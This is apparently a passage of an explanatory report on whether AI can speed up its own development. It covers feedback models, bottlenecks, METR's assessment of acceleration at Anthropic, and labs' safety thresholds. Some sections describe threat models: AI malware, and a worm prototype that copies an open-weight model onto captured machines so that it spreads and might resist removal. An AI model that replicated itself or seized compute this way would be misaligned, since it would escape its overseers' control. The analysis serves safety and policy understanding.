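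An attacker can also manage with a less reliable AI than a researcher can. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. But if a research project consists of ten tasks, and AI succeeds at each 80% of the time, the whole project has only an 11% chance of success when nobody catches the mistakes. In practice, repeated attacks may alert a defender, and a careful AI researcher can check its work and try again, though checking only helps if it can recognise a mistake.

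### Parts of AI design are as easy to score as an exploit

Much of AI development is coding, and anyone can run code to see if it works. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking a mathematical or programming answer is easier than finding one, so developers can have a model produce many answers and train on those that pass.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further, arguing in a passage quoted by Noahpinion in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where great persistence uncovers many fairly easy improvements. He says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that OpenAI's AI has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

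Patel's comparison is a good argument against assuming that AI can't do difficult work. But a computer can check a formal proof without training a new model, while testing many ideas in AI research requires an expensive experiment. Repeated attempts take much more computing when each failure uses eight chips for a day.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of task only partly supports the reply. Its agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests involving code that runs finished models for users. People can test that code too, so being easy to check evidently isn't enough for agents to succeed. The code presumably also has to fit into a large system whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

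Success rates also vary across broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents succeeded at only 29% of requests to build the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests its models. These environments contain the tasks and scoring that researchers use to judge whether a model has improved. AI can make rapid progress when given a reliable score, but it still struggles to build the scoring system.

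The evidence on ideas is more mixed. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining credited all the main ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said they came up with the main idea themselves, but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest AI has begun to contribute to ideas as well as code.

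### Malware has to beat an opponent

Better training methods have one clear advantage over malware because nobody is trying to stop them from working. A software company can make a piece of malware useless by fixing the flaw it depends on, but a training method that makes models learn faster will probably still do so next month.

This makes malware harder than it would seem from AISI's undefended networks, but attackers can look for the least protected target. A worm like the Toronto prototype also doesn't depend on any single flaw, so fixing one would not stop it. And defenders can be slow. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of a project to help defenders, and that fixing them then became the bottleneck.

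AI models keep getting too good for the tests their designers use, although AI designers don't face a hostile defender as malware designers do. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate how long a task they could handle. A developer whose new model gets nearly everything right on a test can't use that test to tell whether the next model is better. Someone has to build a harder test, which OpenAI's agents still often fail to do.

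### AI developers can afford expensive trials

The $3.84 million cost of 10,000 experiments would deter most malware authors, but it is small for a frontier AI company. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of coding agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, which would add up to $3.84 million in less than six months.

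A harder problem can be solved before an easier one if people spend enough money on it. The largest AI companies aim to automate AI research, and no criminal group is likely to match their spending. These companies can also learn from records of their own researchers' work, while malware authors seldom publish such records.

Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at once, but it doesn't always produce answers sooner. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten one-day experiments take ten days however many chips the company owns. Adding agents has a similar limit. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly. He acknowledges that the experiments behind this argument are limited and that better ways of dividing the work could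 change the result.

OpenAI expects available compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. Heavy spending makes AI design more feasible than the cost of a trial suggests, but the need for chips still makes it different from malware. An attacker can hijack other people's computers one at a time, whereas a frontier training run needs very many specialised chips working together, which are much harder to take unnoticed.

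### Copying a model takes no design

An AI system could also spread without designing anything. The Toronto worm copies itself to new machines and runs on the computing power it captures there. Each copy contains the same open-weight model, which people trained.

According to this reply, designing AI is harder than designing malware, but it is not necessarily the task to worry about. If enough copies of an existing model could do serious damage or resist removal, the difficulty of designing a better model would offer little protection.

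However, copying gives an AI system more instances but doesn't make the model more capable. The Toronto experiment used a model small enough to run on one chip, and the largest models need far more equipment, which limits where they could run. The experiment also took place on an isolated network, so it doesn't show that people couldn't remove such a worm from the internet. It does show that success at malware can matter even though it is a poor guide to success at AI design.

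### Whether "harder" means "later"

Designing AI is harder than designing malware when researchers have to choose the question, build a trustworthy test, or predict whether a small gain will hold at full scale. Feedback on all three tasks is slow, expensive or unclear. The argument is much weaker for speeding up training code or monitoring training runs, which AI already does well.

But how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how soon AI will learn it. AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. AI has also improved about equally fast on benchmarks in the two fields. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For METR's broader set of software tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months.

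If AI-led design does come later, the delay depends on how quickly AI improves at real research. Suppose that AI has to handle tasks *n* times longer than it can today, and that the length doubles every *d* months. Then:

waiting time in months = *d* × log₂(*n*)

Suppose that AI-led design requires 80% reliability on research tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, AI would have to handle tasks 600 times longer, which is a little over nine doublings. That would take about three years at four months per doubling, or about nine years at twelve months. If 50% reliability were enough and AI could already manage two-hour tasks, it would take about two years at the faster rate and six at the slower one.

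Naam expects the slower kind of progress, because OpenAI's 80% task length grew much less from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. Others expect AI-led design soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how forecasters brought their dates forward in November after METR's report on Anthropic. He thinks the odds that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 are slightly less than even. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

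At most, the comparison with malware shows that AI-led design will come after capable AI malware. It doesn't show whether the gap will be two years or nine, so it can't settle this disagreement.

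## When improvements in AI research feed on themselves

AI-led design would not automatically lead to the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. A better AI model can speed up the search for the next one, but if each improvement leads only to a smaller one, the gains soon peter out.

Suppose that a new model makes a company's research 10% more productive, that the extra research leads to another improvement R times as large, and so on. If R is below 1, the improvements add up to:

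total gain = 10% ÷ (1 − R)

With R = 0.5, the improvements are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and they total 20%. With R = 0.9, they total 100%. If R is exactly 1, every round adds another 10% and the total grows without limit. If R is above 1, every round adds more than the one before.

A company might not be able to tell early on whether R was above or below 1. After three rounds, the total improvement is 27% if R = 0.9 and 33% if R = 1.1. After ten rounds, the totals are 65% and 159%, but ten rounds would take five years if each took six months.

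### What determines R

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what R depends on. In his model, the speed of AI progress is the product of three quantities:

rate of progress = baseline productivity × ease of further progress × boost from AI

Baseline productivity is what researchers would achieve with their money and chips but without AI's help. Further progress gets harder as AI improves, because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. AI's boost to research depends on how capable AI was some months earlier, because a company needs time to train a better model, test it and put it to work.

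A small improvement in AI therefore makes research more productive but also leaves harder problems behind. Growth is self-amplifying if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty:

R = χ × a ÷ σ > 1

- *a* is how much the improvement would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model.
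- σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

For example, suppose an improvement could make research 6% more productive but makes the remaining problems 4% harder. If the company loses half the gain because its reviewers can't keep up, R is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the gains die away. If faster reviews let it keep 80% of the gain, R is 1.2 and the gains grow, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

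R can therefore exceed 1 while people still lead the research, if they check and use AI's contributions efficiently. It can also stay below 1 after AI has taken over the research, if much of what AI produces fails testing. Self-amplifying growth could therefore begin before or after AI leads the design of AI.

The condition does not depend on baseline productivity. A company that doubles its staff and chips will make faster progress, but it will also use up the easier improvements faster, so R stays the same. The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace, for example, is therefore not enough to show that R is above 1.

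The delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1 either, but it limits how quickly the gains can grow. An extra gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however much research a company does. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain can double at most once every six months.

R also changes over time. It may rise as more of AI's work makes it into the next model, then fall as researchers approach the limits of their current methods. A breakthrough such as a new architecture could make new easy improvements possible and raise R again. Burtsev therefore allows for several bursts of rapid progress with slower periods between them.

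He illustrates this with five scenarios in which AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), or competence across a broad range of tasks, and then superintelligence. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, an estimate he based loosely on expert surveys. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

| Strength of feedback | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
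|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strengths of feedback to show different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts. But the table shows that feedback can bring AGI and superintelligence forward by years without R staying above 1. With weak feedback, R never comes close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier. With moderate feedback, R rises above 1 only briefly and falls back well before AGI, which still arrives 11 years early.

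Several developers can also produce self-amplifying growth together when none of them could alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 and learn from each other through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If a 10% improvement at either company leads to a further 7% improvement there and a 4% improvement at its rival, the total is 11%, so R for the pair is 1.1. For larger groups, Burtsev puts all these effects in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue as R.

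In his scenario with three open developers, none of which has an R above 1, superintelligence follows AGI in 2.8 years. It takes 6.1 years with three secretive developers, even though they put in more effort and one of them starts with an R of exactly 1. A regulator who measured R only inside individual companies could miss the growth.

But nobody has measured R inside any company. Burtsev acknowledges that existing evidence doesn't give separate values for *a*, χ and σ. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much a better model raises the productivity of later research.

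### The returns to research

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have used a model from economics to ask what would happen once AI did all the research. Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the question in a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and code. The model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

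dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- *A* is software efficiency. If *A* doubles, a company needs half as much compute to reach the same capability.
- dA/dt is how fast *A* is rising.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

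Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

Full automation changes this because the researchers are now software too. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β. The condition for acceleration is usually written as:

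r = λ ÷ β > 1

The ratio *r* is called the returns to research. If research effort keeps doubling at a steady pace, software efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. When *r* is below 1, progress slows even though AI researchers keep multiplying. When *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

The best-known recent estimates of *r* are above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

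*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower value of *r*, even though Whitfill co-wrote it. It divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, which is on the boundary.

This value depends heavily on which estimate of software progress they use. They also list a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1. Another, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, puts progress in pretraining frontier models at 2.5-fold a year, for an *r* of about 0.8. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless software progress has sped up to match, *r* is lower than these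 figures imply. The data are compatible with both explosive growth and growth that fizzles out.

If *r* stayed above 1 indefinitely, software efficiency would become infinite at a definite date, which is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is a stricter condition than economic models suggest. Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so progress could still accelerate even though infinite efficiency is impossible.

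### Bottlenecks

The returns-to-research model counts all research as one kind of labour, but AI speeds up some kinds of work far more than others. A formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that AI accelerates, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. If *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the accelerated work shrinks from 80% of the original time to 8%. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 28% of the original time and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if the accelerated work took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 5.

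| Share accelerated (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Bottlenecks weaken the feedback as well as limiting the speed-up. With *p* = 0.8, making AI's part of the work 10% faster at first makes research as a whole about 8% faster. Once AI's part is ten times faster, another 10% speeds up research by less than 3%, and after a hundredfold gain, by less than half a percent. R could therefore start above 1 and fall below it even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

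Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI would rapidly improve the parts of training it is good at, then progress would stall on the rest. Some parts can also improve only so much. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

Thousands of brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the chips that run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, but researchers can already make some predictions about larger models from very small experiments.

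Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress was only 1.5-fold a year at small scale and faster at the frontier, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. In an extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping until a company had more compute. But companies have been building ever larger computers, so their researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit them. With compute fixed, the researchers might find other algorithms.

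**Experiment time.** A frontier training run can take three months or more. If a company now takes a year to produce a new model, and three months of that is training, then doing everything else instantly would let it produce models at most four times as often. The company might get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, or by making training more efficient so that a shorter run reaches the same level. Chan and colleagues think these workarounds could help but say it is unclear how much.

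**Human judgement.** If choosing questions and interpreting results takes people 10% of the total time, and AI can't help with either, research can't become more than ten times faster. AI may also run out of improvements that need little judgement. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people.

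METR has looked for this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the same task with budgets of up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already improved the starting code many times and made most of the easy gains.

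The main reply to all three bottlenecks is that AI may find ways to use less of the scarce input. The formula treats the slow 20% as fixed, but an AI that could recognise bad ideas before anyone tested them might halve the number of experiments. If that halved the slow part, the speed-up in the example would rise from 3.6 to 5.6, and its ceiling from 5 to 10. Better judgement could also let AI take over decisions that people now make. For the speed-up to keep growing, AI would have to keep shrinking the slow part, since whatever stays fixed eventually sets a new ceiling.

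A company can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips, which help it make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can strengthen the feedback even if the loop in software research is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. The economic loop is slower, though, because factories and data centres take years to build.

### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

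Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any additional people or chips, is:

r × g × 6.5 > 1

*r* is the returns to research, which they set at 1. The 6.5 comes from data on how ECI scores rise with training compute, and means that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The unknown is *g*, the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point. The condition holds when *g* is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

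A 10% rise in software efficiency raises the ECI score by about 0.65 points. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, productivity then rises by about 10%, which eventually leads to another 10% rise in software efficiency. If each point adds less than 15%, each round of gains is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *g* has recently been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

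In the terms of the opening example, their figures give an R of about 0.6. But with the 1.2 to 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill found for *r*, the same calculation gives 0.7 to 1.1. So the conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on the value of *r*, which nobody has estimated precisely.

The 9% could also be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is probably much too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But the latest point may have added more than the average over all 16. If Claude had made engineers only 1.3 times as productive by the halfway point, the last eight points would have added about 15% each. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising.

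Two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would become three times faster by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both forecasts predate the 2026 models.

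Even self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to some abilities, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in fields where a computer can quickly check the answer, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still spread if AI discovered, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

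### The 22-author paper

Chan and colleagues published their paper on September 28, 2026. Its 22 authors include Davidson and Eth, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

They conclude that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's models, one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Even at the current rate of efficiency gains, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years.

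They are less certain that the workforce could overcome the bottlenecks. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, but they call the evidence on compute mixed and say there is no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. They expect a shortage of data to matter less in AI research than in fields such as biology, where AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

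The paper relies on Cunningham and colleagues for its judgement that productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold but are "likely approaching" it. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about how close the threshold is, and the calibration behind that judgement is still loose despite the 22 signatures.

Chan and colleagues also define an intelligence explosion differently, as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a large enough one-off speed-up would qualify, even if it didn't feed on itself. Compressing a year of progress into a month takes a 12-fold speed-up. By the bottleneck formula, this is impossible if more than about 8% of the work still takes as long as it does now.

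To reduce the uncertainty, the authors want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help to estimate *r*. They also want governments to prepare ways to slow automated research without waiting for clear evidence of an explosion, because by then progress might be too fast for normal policymaking. In Burtsev's model, growth that has only just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary progress, which is another reason to prepare early.

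## How much AI is speeding up AI development

The best public evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In an assessment published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the current gain probably came from AI.

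METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research gets harder as it advances, and AI progress depends heavily on adding compute, so other inputs would have to grow a lot to double the overall pace. The result also matters for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at an AI-caused doubling of that pace.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined a lot of internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done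 on its own. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

In exchange for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own conclusions depended on the removed material. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

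METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

The main published estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's posts that include new versions of METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR's estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year:

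speed-up = recent points per year ÷ earlier points per year = 29 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.9

Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the data, is 1.5 to 2.8.

This calculation treats a point as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If points have become easier to gain as models improve, research has sped up by less than 1.9 times. It could also have sped up by more, because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on more and more of the benchmarks, which leaves little room for further improvement to show up in the scores.

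METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said that lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the testing and safety document published with that model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between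 July and October.

Mowshowitz points out that without those models, the scores could also be explained by Anthropic making one big jump with Mythos and otherwise keeping its old pace. The distinction matters because a faster pace would keep adding to the lead after a one-time jump had stopped doing so. METR's data count against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that they also fit quite well with a jump plus a smaller increase in pace, to 1.63 times the earlier rate.

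### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

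People can speed up benchmark progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute to run each model. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions.

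The same could be true of Anthropic's index, which covers well-specified tasks with clear answers that a model can practise against. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. An AI model could improve twice as fast at benchmark problems without improving any faster at choosing research questions.

The earlier period might also be a poor baseline, because METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a typical pace would have been 20% faster, for example, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR also found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes understated real-world gains, so the true figure could be higher.

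None of this acceleration required AI to lead the design work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI still can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Why employees' estimates are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains from AI than the benchmarks suggest. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain that staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

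People can also be badly wrong about their own productivity, even about whether AI helps them at all. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes an experiment from early 2025 in which METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 real tasks from 16 experienced software developers. The developers thought that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools were much weaker then, so the result is weak evidence of how productive Anthropic's staff are now.

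METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the gap between how much people think AI helps and how much it does.

"12 times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied a strict definition to an earlier estimate of four times. Under that definition, AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post described a fourfold gain of this kind as very unlikely. A gain of 12 times would mean doing 96 hours of work in an eight-hour day.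 But an employee thinking only of the tasks that AI does well could also answer "12 times", which would be a less extraordinary claim.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful as before, and the several standard economic models he tried all implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because much of the extra code may be of little value.

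### How 12 times could become 2 times

A gain of 12 times for employees does not necessarily contradict a gain of 2 times for the company. Suppose that AI makes some of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone. With *p* as the share of the original time spent on the faster work, the bottleneck formula gives:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ 12)

If *p* is 55%, the work AI doesn't speed up takes 45% of the original time and the work it does speed up takes a little under 5%. The company's research then goes about twice as fast. This assumes AI caused the whole gain. If it caused 80% of the gain, as METR guesses, AI alone made research 1.8 times as fast, and *p* is 48%.

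| Speed-up caused by AI | Share of work that AI would have to make 12 times faster |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25% |
| 1.8 | 48% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 73% |

The polls can't confirm METR's estimate because nobody has measured *p*. As the table shows, an answer of 12 is compatible with almost all of METR's range, and also with a company whose progress has barely changed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approaches the question from the other direction, by asking how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

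1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, so software has to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. She uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
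3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain in labour has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that employees report, but acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With the equal weights in the first two steps, and leaving out the third, a 12-fold gain in labour would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. A twofold gain, the bottom of Kwa's range, would make it about 1.2 times as fast. The polls make an overall doubling plausible, but they are too unreliable to count as independent support for it.

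### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This matters because such bottlenecks are the main reason to expect the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research to fade. But METR isn't confident in this finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

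Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index (the company's measure of how much of its research work AI leads) and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

Both extrapolations infer a lot from a short period. A year of scores can show that progress has become faster, but it is much harder to tell whether it is still accelerating. Cotra's third step is another reason for caution, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to make researchers ever more productive just to hold progress at twice its old rate. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

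### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have written thresholds for automated research into their safety policies. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
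- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold at fully automated AI research, which is much harder to reach. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. It said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lower threshold applied to AI that helped every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

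Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds. The first would be reached when AI had substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and the second when AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

According to the bottleneck formula, if AI made part of the research 12 times faster, that part would have to be 55% of the total work to double the pace of progress, and 87% to make it five times as fast. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's twofold threshold while people still did a large share of the research, but it would have to automate most of the work to reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

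### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

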